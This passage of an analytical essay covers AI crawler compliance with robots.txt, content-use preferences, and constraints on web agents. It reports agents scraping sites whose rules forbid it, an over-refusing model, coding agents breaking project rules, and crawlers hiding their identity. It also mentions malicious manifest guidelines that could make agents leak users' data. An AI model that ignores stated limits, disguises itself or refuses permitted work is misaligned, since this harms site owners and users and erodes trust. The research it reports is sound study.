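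Kim and colleagues reported less reassuring results the same year. They varied the robots.txt rules on their institution's servers and analysed 40 days of logs, which included visits from 130 bots that identified themselves. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt. Mehri and colleagues cite this study as a reason to treat robots.txt only as a record of preferences.

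The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Liu and colleagues mostly tested the main crawlers of large companies, while Kim and colleagues included any bot that identified itself by name. Bots can also easily fake a name, and *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), a study of how news sites use robots.txt, attributes some of the apparent violations to bots that do this. The IETF's architecture board, the IAB, concluded from a workshop in September 2024 that AI companies had not coordinated how they treat the file and that their crawlers differed considerably. All of this evidence is at least a year old and may be out of date, since a company can change its crawler in a day.

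In October 2026, Fox's *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* still found that robots.txt works for training and search crawlers but that most fetchers acting for a user ignore it. Companies can argue that such a fetch is the user's own visit. Site owners can therefore rely on robots.txt most for refusing training and least for refusing the use of a page in an answer.

### Percentages from interested firms

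TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bots' requests went against robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. TollBit sells publishers a way to charge bots for access, so it benefits if publishers stop trusting robots.txt.

A rise like this can happen even if no bot has become less compliant. Suppose a fetcher ignores robots.txt and sends 100 requests to each of ten sites. If one site disallows it, 10% of its requests break a rule. If three more sites do the same, the share rises to 40%. TollBit's figure also combines all AI bots, including fetchers whose operators never promised to follow robots.txt. This makes it a poor measure of how often operators break their promises, though it is useful for tracking how often publishers' wishes go unmet.

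Known Agents' *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard* argues instead that the great majority of AI companies' own training crawlers follow robots.txt, and it accuses vendors of blocking tools of selective framing. Known Agents' product is worth more if robots.txt works, but its claim fits the results for training crawlers in the table above. That claim and TollBit's could both be true.

A figure from November 2026 sounds worse than either. Abu-Fadel reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days, and that only 0.15% of these were for robots.txt. The numbers come from ScalePost, an AI visibility firm that tracked more than 50 publisher properties. They may suggest that the crawlers hardly ever look at the rules, but the arithmetic points the other way:

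1,000,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,500,000 requests for robots.txt

1,500,000 ÷ 30 days ÷ 50 properties = 1,000 requests per property per day

A crawler needs a fresh copy of the file only about once a day, however many pages it fetches. A thousand requests a day would be plenty, even if each company runs several crawlers and each property has several web addresses. The average could still hide a crawler that never checks the file, and it does not show whether the crawlers obeyed what they read.

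HasData's finding about Google needs similar care. In ten test queries, Google's AI Mode cited 52 domains from HasData's sample, and more than half of them refused at least one AI crawler. But AI Mode draws on pages that Google's ordinary search crawler collects, and a rule against GPTBot or even Google-Extended does not apply to that crawler. The sites had not refused it, though they may well have wanted to stay out of AI Mode.

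Cloudflare made the best-known accusation against a single company in August 2025. According to *terms.txt*, it documented that Perplexity had fetched pages from sites that disallowed its declared crawler, using requests that did not identify Perplexity as their source. Perplexity denied this and argued that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's. Cloudflare sells protection against such crawlers, but its evidence is hard to dismiss because it sees traffic across a very large number of sites. That also makes the evidence difficult for anyone else to reproduce.

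### What a server log leaves out

All these studies depend on records of requests. In simplified form, an entry in the magazine's server log might look like this:

```
14 Nov 2026 09:12:44  203.0.113.7  GET /essays/tides.html  200  GPTBot
```

The log entry records when the request arrived, the network address it came from, the page requested, the name the program gave, and that the server sent the page (code 200). If the magazine had disallowed that page and the request really came from OpenAI, the entry would be good evidence of a breach. The magazine can check the network address against the list that OpenAI publishes, but not every company publishes one. Jesus and Morrison describe a draft IETF standard, Web Bot Auth, under which a crawler would sign its requests so that a site could check who sent them.

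A signature would still not show what happened to the essay afterwards. A crawler's name is a weak guide to how content will be used, because companies may use one copy for several purposes. PPC Land reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, the company may use the results of a single crawl for both training and search. *terms.txt* cites data in which mixed-purpose crawlers make more than a third of classifiable crawler requests.

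The essay can also reach a model without a visit from the company's training crawler. One route, which Liu and colleagues and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti all mention, begins when ChatGPT-User fetches the essay for a reader. The text becomes part of the conversation, and the company later trains on its users' conversations. The company can also get the essay from a supplier. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for publishers, told reporters that the companies backing the shared training token had not promised to avoid buying from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl. In both cases, the magazine's log would look the same whether or not the company had respected the magazine's refusal to allow training.

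The newer signals, "train-ai=n" and the shared token, do not affect fetching, so an experiment with test sites and logs cannot confirm that companies follow them. The good results for GPTBot and ClaudeBot show that OpenAI and Anthropic can follow a rule about fetching, which is some reason to trust them with a rule about use. OpenAI has promised to publish details when it implements the token, but these will describe what the company intends, and outsiders will have no way to compare them with what it does.

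### Checking what went into a model

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) argued in a 2024 position paper that control "requires more than just opting out of crawling" and that standards for provenance and transparency might also be needed. FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset of educational web pages for training models, offers such transparency by recording each text's address and the date Common Crawl collected it. This information let Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compare 25,000 addresses from each release since 2015 with current robots.txt files. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from sites that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from those pages.

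Many of the refusals came after the collection, so these were not breaches. To find breaches, a researcher would have to compare each page with the site's robots.txt file from the day the page was collected. Common Crawl archives dated copies of robots.txt, so this is feasible for many sites. With a closed model, nobody outside the company has the list of pages to compare. The summaries that the EU requires name only the most heavily scraped domains, so they can't show how a single essay was treated.

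A company could make the check possible by keeping four facts about every page: its address, the date of the fetch, the preference it found, and the training runs that used the page. An independent auditor would not need to examine the whole record. Suppose the auditor picks 300 refused pages at random and finds none of them in the training data. If the company had in fact trained on 1% of refused pages, the chance of such a clean result would be

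0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. The auditor could then be fairly confident that the true share was below 1%. That sounds strict, but if a billion pages carried refusals, 1% would still be ten million pages, so a serious audit would need a larger sample.

The auditor would also need access to the training data itself, since a company could leave pages out of its own record. The auditor would have to search that data for the text of a page as well as its address, because a copy of the tides essay that a fan had posted on a blog could be in the data even if the magazine's page was not.

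## What carries over to instructing AI agents

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot what the magazine's essay on tides says about spring tides. A program fetches the essay, and the model answers from it. If the magazine's robots.txt disallows AI crawlers, should the program have fetched the essay?

The magazine can argue that it is a crawler like any other, because software requests the page and nobody sees the advertisements on it. The chatbot company can reply that the program stands in for the reader, who could have opened the essay in a browser, and that robots.txt has never applied to browsers. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, point out that the robots.txt standard defines rules for automated clients and does not mention fetches that a user triggers. The companies therefore decide for themselves:

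| Company | Stated policy for fetches on a user's behalf | What Chen and colleagues observed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Robots.txt rules "may not apply", because a person starts the fetch | No requests for robots.txt |
| Anthropic | Its bots respect robots.txt, with no exemption for such fetches | A request for robots.txt in the hour before 99.9% of page requests |
| xAI | None | No request they could attribute to xAI, whose program gives an ordinary browser's name |

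Chen and colleagues ran their tests between September and November 2026 on two sites of their own. Both sites were open to every crawler, so the results show whether a program checks the rules but not whether it obeys a refusal.

Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity in August 2025 was partly about the same question. Cloudflare set up new domains, disallowed all crawlers in robots.txt, and found that Perplexity could still answer questions about the sites' contents. Perplexity disputed the evidence and also argued that an assistant looking up a page for a user is not a crawler building a database. Cloudflare praised OpenAI at the time because ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped, but OpenAI seems to have moved towards Perplexity's position since then.

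That position is reasonable for one fetch on behalf of one reader. It is weaker if the company keeps the page and uses it to answer other people, which a reader's browser does not do. Chen and colleagues tested the companies' programming interfaces by asking about a page from one account and then from another. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered the second account from a stored copy in every completed trial. OpenAI kept copies for about half an hour, and the other two often for a day or more. It would make sense to treat the fetch as the reader's visit and any reuse for other people as the company's own use, although Chen and colleagues do not propose this rule. AIPREF has not settled the matter, since its editors have yet to decide whether a user who supplies only a web address has "directly provided" the page.

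### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent can also act on a site instead of just reading it. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that shops on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 a district judge found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, but the appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

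On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the order, holding that it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). This conclusion depends on how Comet works, which Rijo describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers.

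The panel returned the case to the district court. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep the agent out. The case continues, and the ruling concerns only whether Amazon was likely to win under two computer crime laws. Rijo notes that Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's reading of the law, quotes the court as saying there is "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for such agents.

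Judging by the court's reasoning, the ruling probably helps ChatGPT-User and Claude-User less than Comet, though the court did not decide this. Chen and colleagues traced those two programs' requests to one or two cloud networks, so the companies' own systems appear to contact the site.

### Three designs for agents

A site that dislikes what agents do can try to block them. But blocking also keeps out the ones it would welcome, and *Get In, Decide, Prove*, a benchmark for online shops, cites research in which challenges such as CAPTCHAs did not reliably stop agents (*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026)). Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called agent-permissions.json, in which a site states what agents may do on its pages. An airline might publish these rules, shown here without the file's required metadata:

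```
{
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#search", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "rate_limit":
        { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 } } },
    { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#payment", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Hold seats that the customer does not intend to buy." }
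  ]
}
```

The selector picks out a part of the page, such as a button. An agent may click the search button ten times an hour, and it may submit the payment form only after a person confirms. The software that operates the browser can check these rules before each click and block a forbidden one, even if the model has output an instruction to make it. No button corresponds to the guideline about holding seats, so the agent's software adds the sentence to the model's instructions, and Marro and colleagues concede that this cannot guarantee compliance. The file can also point agents to an interface made for programs, which is usually more reliable than clicking through pages.

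A malicious site could write a "guideline" that tells the agent to reveal its user's data, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the guidelines file as untrusted. AIPREF's format avoids this risk because a program that accepts only "y" or "n" can't be given such an instruction.

Another weakness the manifest shares with AIPREF is that agents may ignore optional fields they do not recognise. If a later version added a price limit as a modifier, an older agent could read "may buy, up to €200" as "may buy". Marro and colleagues built a library for agents and a tool for site owners, but they report no experiment on whether agents comply.

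Sites can give agents their rules in a manifest, and users can give sites their own rules for an agent through authenticated delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) builds on OAuth, the protocol people use to let one online service use their account at another. The agent presents three credentials: one identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and one records what the user has authorised the agent to do. If a traveller has authorised only bookings, an airline can accept a booking from her agent but refuse to let it change her password. She relies on the airline, rather than the agent, to enforce that limit.

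IEEE 7012, a standard from the engineering association IEEE for machine-readable personal privacy terms, covers what the airline does with her data afterwards. Her software offers the site a standard agreement from a short list published by a neutral organisation. If the site accepts, both sides keep a record. Unlike AIPREF's preferences, the terms are meant to become a contract, but sites don't have to accept them.

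| Design | Who sets the limits | Who has to read them | What stops a reader who ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPREF | Usually a site | Companies that obtain its content | Nothing in the format |
| Permission manifest | A site | Users' agents | Browser software, for rules about page elements |
| Authenticated delegation | A user | Sites that the agent visits | The site refuses the request |
| IEEE 7012 | A user | Sites that receive her data | Contract law, if the site accepted |

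AIPREF has mostly avoided users' own preferences. A participant raised an IEEE standard on them at the March 2026 meeting. According to an AI-generated summary from the IETF, which does not name the standard, the reply was that user-level controls are relevant but "fraught".

### From site owners' preferences to users' instructions

A person who delegates a task has a problem much like the magazine's. She wants to state limits once and have any agent read them the same way. Three premises would support using content preferences as a model:

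1. People can state their constraints as an actor, an object, a use and a condition.
2. Programs read a small shared vocabulary more uniformly than prose.
3. The program that reads a constraint is willing to comply with it.

This argument is a reconstruction, not one that AIPREF's designers make for their vocabulary. No experiment has tested the whole argument. The evidence comes from related questions, such as whether coding agents follow a project's rules.

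Many workplace rules fit the template in the first premise. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) describes a tool that turns written access rules into code by extracting a decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose from each. A rule such as "Only accountants may export invoices, and only during an audit" is easy to break down this way.

Personal information is harder to label. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Helen Nissenbaum argues that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting where someone disclosed it. She later described each flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type and terms of transmission. A doctor may tell a cardiologist about a patient's heart condition but may not tell the patient's employer. The fact and the sender are the same in both cases, so labeling the fact "medical" cannot distinguish them.

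A longer template, such as Nissenbaum's five parameters, would work for any single constraint a person thinks of, but not for the whole set they expect an agent to respect. With 20 types of information, 30 kinds of recipient and five sets of terms, a person would face 3,000 combinations. They would know the right answer in most cases when one came up, but they would never write them all down. This argument is an inference from Nissenbaum's theory, since she was not writing about AI agents.

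### Does a fixed vocabulary work better than prose?

The wording of a prose rule can matter a great deal. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the instruction files of software projects and gave coding agents 86 tasks. The agents had to put a certain comment into every Python function they added or changed. The researchers wrote the rule in four ways and counted the sessions in which an agent followed it throughout:

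| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment..." | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function..." | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without..." | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The conditional wording did worse than the direct one with every model, though for Qwen3-Coder-Next the differences were too small to mean much. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the agent must first judge whether its own action meets the condition and can easily overlook the rule. They tested only one rule, with one sentence for each style, and ran the last two models in different agent software from the first two. Even so, someone writing a rule for "any agent" cannot know which wording will work.

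There is poor evidence that a structured format is safer than prose when the reader is a language model. In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) tested a filter that stops programmers from sending passwords and other sensitive material to coding agents. A model read the filter's policy either as prose or as JSON with the same content, then classified 927 prompts. It was right 96.8% of the time with prose and 90.7% with JSON.

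The JSON structure did not help, but the difference between the JSON and prose versions is smaller than it looks. Based on the published error rates, the JSON version missed about 27 sensitive prompts and wrongly blocked about seven harmless ones, or 34 in all, compared with 30 for prose. Its 90.7% accuracy implies about 86 errors, but the rest were presumably prompts it referred for human review. Park and colleagues had also refined the policy as prose, which may have favoured that version.

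The prose policy blocked between 64.1% and 96.5% of sensitive prompts, depending on the model. The second premise depends on structure narrowing that range, but Park and colleagues tried the JSON version on only one model, so their experiment cannot show whether it would.

Ordinary software is much more consistent. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), researchers used a language model to help turn prose rules into code, then loaded the code into the Policy Machine, an access-control program from the US standards institute NIST. The program gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests. However, it could not check conditions, so one version of the rules granted conditional permissions whether or not the conditions were met.

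A small vocabulary therefore seems to help because ordinary code can read it, and most of that advantage may be lost if a language model reads it instead. This is an inference, since neither experiment compared code with a language model on the same rules.

Using code to enforce preferences moves some of the difficulty to writing the rules and labeling the content. The Policy Machine's perfect score shows that it applied the rules it received, not that those rules matched the original prose. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), on a similar translation system, warns that ambiguous or context-dependent wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules. An access-control program can reliably withhold every file labeled "medical", but a person or a model has to attach the labels. The best argument for code is that a user can read a short list of rules and correct it before the agent starts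 work, whereas she cannot inspect a model's interpretation of her sentence in the same way.

### Agents that read the rules and carry on

Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *ScrapeBench*, tested whether agents follow the rules of strangers' websites. They collected the terms of service and robots.txt files of 1,895 popular sites and found that 1,626 prohibited scraping in at least one of them. They then asked six agents to "scrape the landing page" of each site, with different additions to the request. The table shows how often each agent left a site alone if it prohibited scraping:

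| Addition to the request | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K2.5 | Grok 4.2 | Qwen3 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | 11% | Near 0% |
| Links to the site's rules | 41.5% | 16.6% | 14.2% | 4.7% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Full text of the rules and a strong legal warning | 85.9% | 85.7% | 60.6% | 62.7% | 59.7% | 13.8% |
| "Ignore the website's robots.txt and terms of use" | 99.7% | 41.6% | 11.7% | 9.5% | 0.6% | 1.7% |

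When the request included links, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms 82.8% of the time, but it still scraped most of the sites. Claude's 99.7% in the last row is weak evidence of compliance, because with that wording it also refused 98.5% of the sites that did not prohibit scraping. It apparently reacted to the suspicious request rather than the site's policy.

Some of these failures were disagreements about which document applies. Imperial and colleagues examined 1,260 violations, and in 535 of them the agent had given a reason. In 69.7% of those 535 cases, the agent found no ban in robots.txt, treated that as permission, as crawlers do, and disregarded terms that explicitly prohibited scraping. At 1,024 of the 1,626 sites, only the terms prohibited scraping, so an agent that obeyed robots.txt and read nothing else would have scored 37%.

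The test also counted even a single fetch of a page the user had named as a scraping violation, although some people would call that the user's own visit. The 180 human participants had to decide whether to press a button to scrape each site. When they got the plain request, they left prohibited sites alone 48.9% of the time. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

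These results are evidence against the premise that the system reading a preference is willing to comply with it, at least when the rule comes from a stranger and the user asks for the opposite. An instruction such as "share nothing medical" comes from the user herself. A company that sells agents would lose customers if its agents ignored such instructions, whereas a company that trains on a page against its owner's wishes may lose nothing. We can therefore reasonably expect more willingness to follow users' instructions to their agents than to follow AIPREF preferences.

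An agent that is willing to follow a rule may still fail to do so reliably, though. Claude Opus 5 broke the rule about Python comments in more than a fifth of sessions even with the best wording, although the rule was in the project's own instructions and no one had asked the agent to break it. Tsuchida and colleagues also cite a July 2026 study of open-source projects whose rules barred agents from contributing in certain cases. None of the four models in that study complied, even with the exact rule in the prompt.

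*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) uses the term "Pretty Please enforcement" for putting a policy in the prompt and hoping the agent complies. Unlike publishers, users can often block access instead. The magazine has to send out its essay if it wants people to read it, and after that it depends on the recipient. A user can keep a medical file out of the agent's reach from the start, so she doesn't need the third premise for constraints on access. She still needs it for information that the agent must see to do its job.

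### "Use my calendar to book travel, share nothing medical"

Suppose Lena gives an agent this instruction before a conference in Lisbon. Her calendar contains these entries:

```
Mon 10:00                Dr Osei, oncology
Wed-Fri                  Conference, Lisbon
Fri 20:00                Mum's birthday dinner
Every third Tue, 08:00   St Mary's
```

In an invented notation modelled on AIPREF, her instruction might become:

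```
read-calendar=y;purpose=travel, share-calendar=y;purpose=travel, share-medical=n
```

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as sharing. If the agent's model runs on a company's servers, the agent sends "Dr Osei, oncology" to that company as soon as it reads the calendar. Under a literal reading of the rule, the agent has broken it before looking for a flight. Lena presumably means sharing with airlines, hotels and other outsiders. AIPREF's abandoned category for AI output raised a similar question.

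The scope of "medical" is also unclear. The oncology appointment is medical, but St Mary's could be a hospital, a church or a school. Even if the agent hides both names, it may tell her employer's travel desk that she is unavailable to fly every third Tuesday morning. A colleague who knows that chemotherapy often follows a three-week cycle could guess why. Each date is harmless alone, and a vocabulary that labels entries one at a time cannot label the pattern. The recipient also matters, as Nissenbaum's theory would predict, because an airline that sees one booking learns much less from the same dates than her employer does.

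Lena's instruction doesn't mention money, hotels, or whether the agent may move the birthday dinner if the only affordable flight lands at nine. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares such gaps to those in a contract. No contract covers every event, because the parties cannot foresee them all and writing them down is expensive. Human employees fill the gaps from law, custom and a sense of what the employer would want. A machine that follows only the written terms has none of these to draw on. A larger vocabulary would let Lena close some of the gaps in her instruction, but only those she foresaw.

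An agent does have an option that a crawler lacks, because it can ask. The choice between failing open and failing closed then gains a third option, with a cost c for interrupting Lena. If p is again the probability of an objection, H the harm of acting against it and L the loss from holding back needlessly, asking is best when

c < p × H and c < (1 − p) × L

Suppose an agent could move a user's dinner so that she can take a flight that is €100 cheaper. If there is a 70% chance that she would object, and she would pay €200 to avoid that mistake, moving the dinner without asking has an expected cost of €140. Leaving it as it is has an expected cost of €30, because there is a 30% chance that she would have accepted the change and saved €100. The agent should ask unless she would pay more than €30 to avoid the interruption. A crawler cannot ask the owners of a billion pages what they prefer.

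Suppose Lena also had a knee operation last month, and the airline's form asks whether she needs a wheelchair. Her instruction to book travel suggests answering "yes", but her instruction to share nothing medical forbids that answer. Under AIPREF's combining rule, the restriction takes precedence, so the agent leaves the question blank and Lena has to walk across a large airport. If the form requires an answer, "no" would be false. A magazine rarely loses much when an AI system doesn't use its content, but here the restriction can harm the person who wrote it. The agent ought to stop and ask Lena, but a rule with only two outcomes doesn't include that option.

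Lena's instruction lets the agent use her calendar only for booking travel. The agent can respect that limit while it works, and its software can withdraw access to the calendar once she has her ticket. But neither can check whether the airline later uses her travel dates for advertising. Terms under IEEE 7012 could prohibit that if the airline accepted them, but Lena would be as unlikely to detect a breach as the magazine is to detect its essays in a training run.

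Lena could avoid most of the privacy problem by giving the agent less information. Some calendar services can share the times when a person is busy without the names of appointments. The agent then can't leak "oncology", even if it misreads her instruction. But it also can't see that Wednesday to Friday is the trip itself, that Friday evening is a birthday, or that she must not miss the Monday appointment. She would have to tell it those things in prose.
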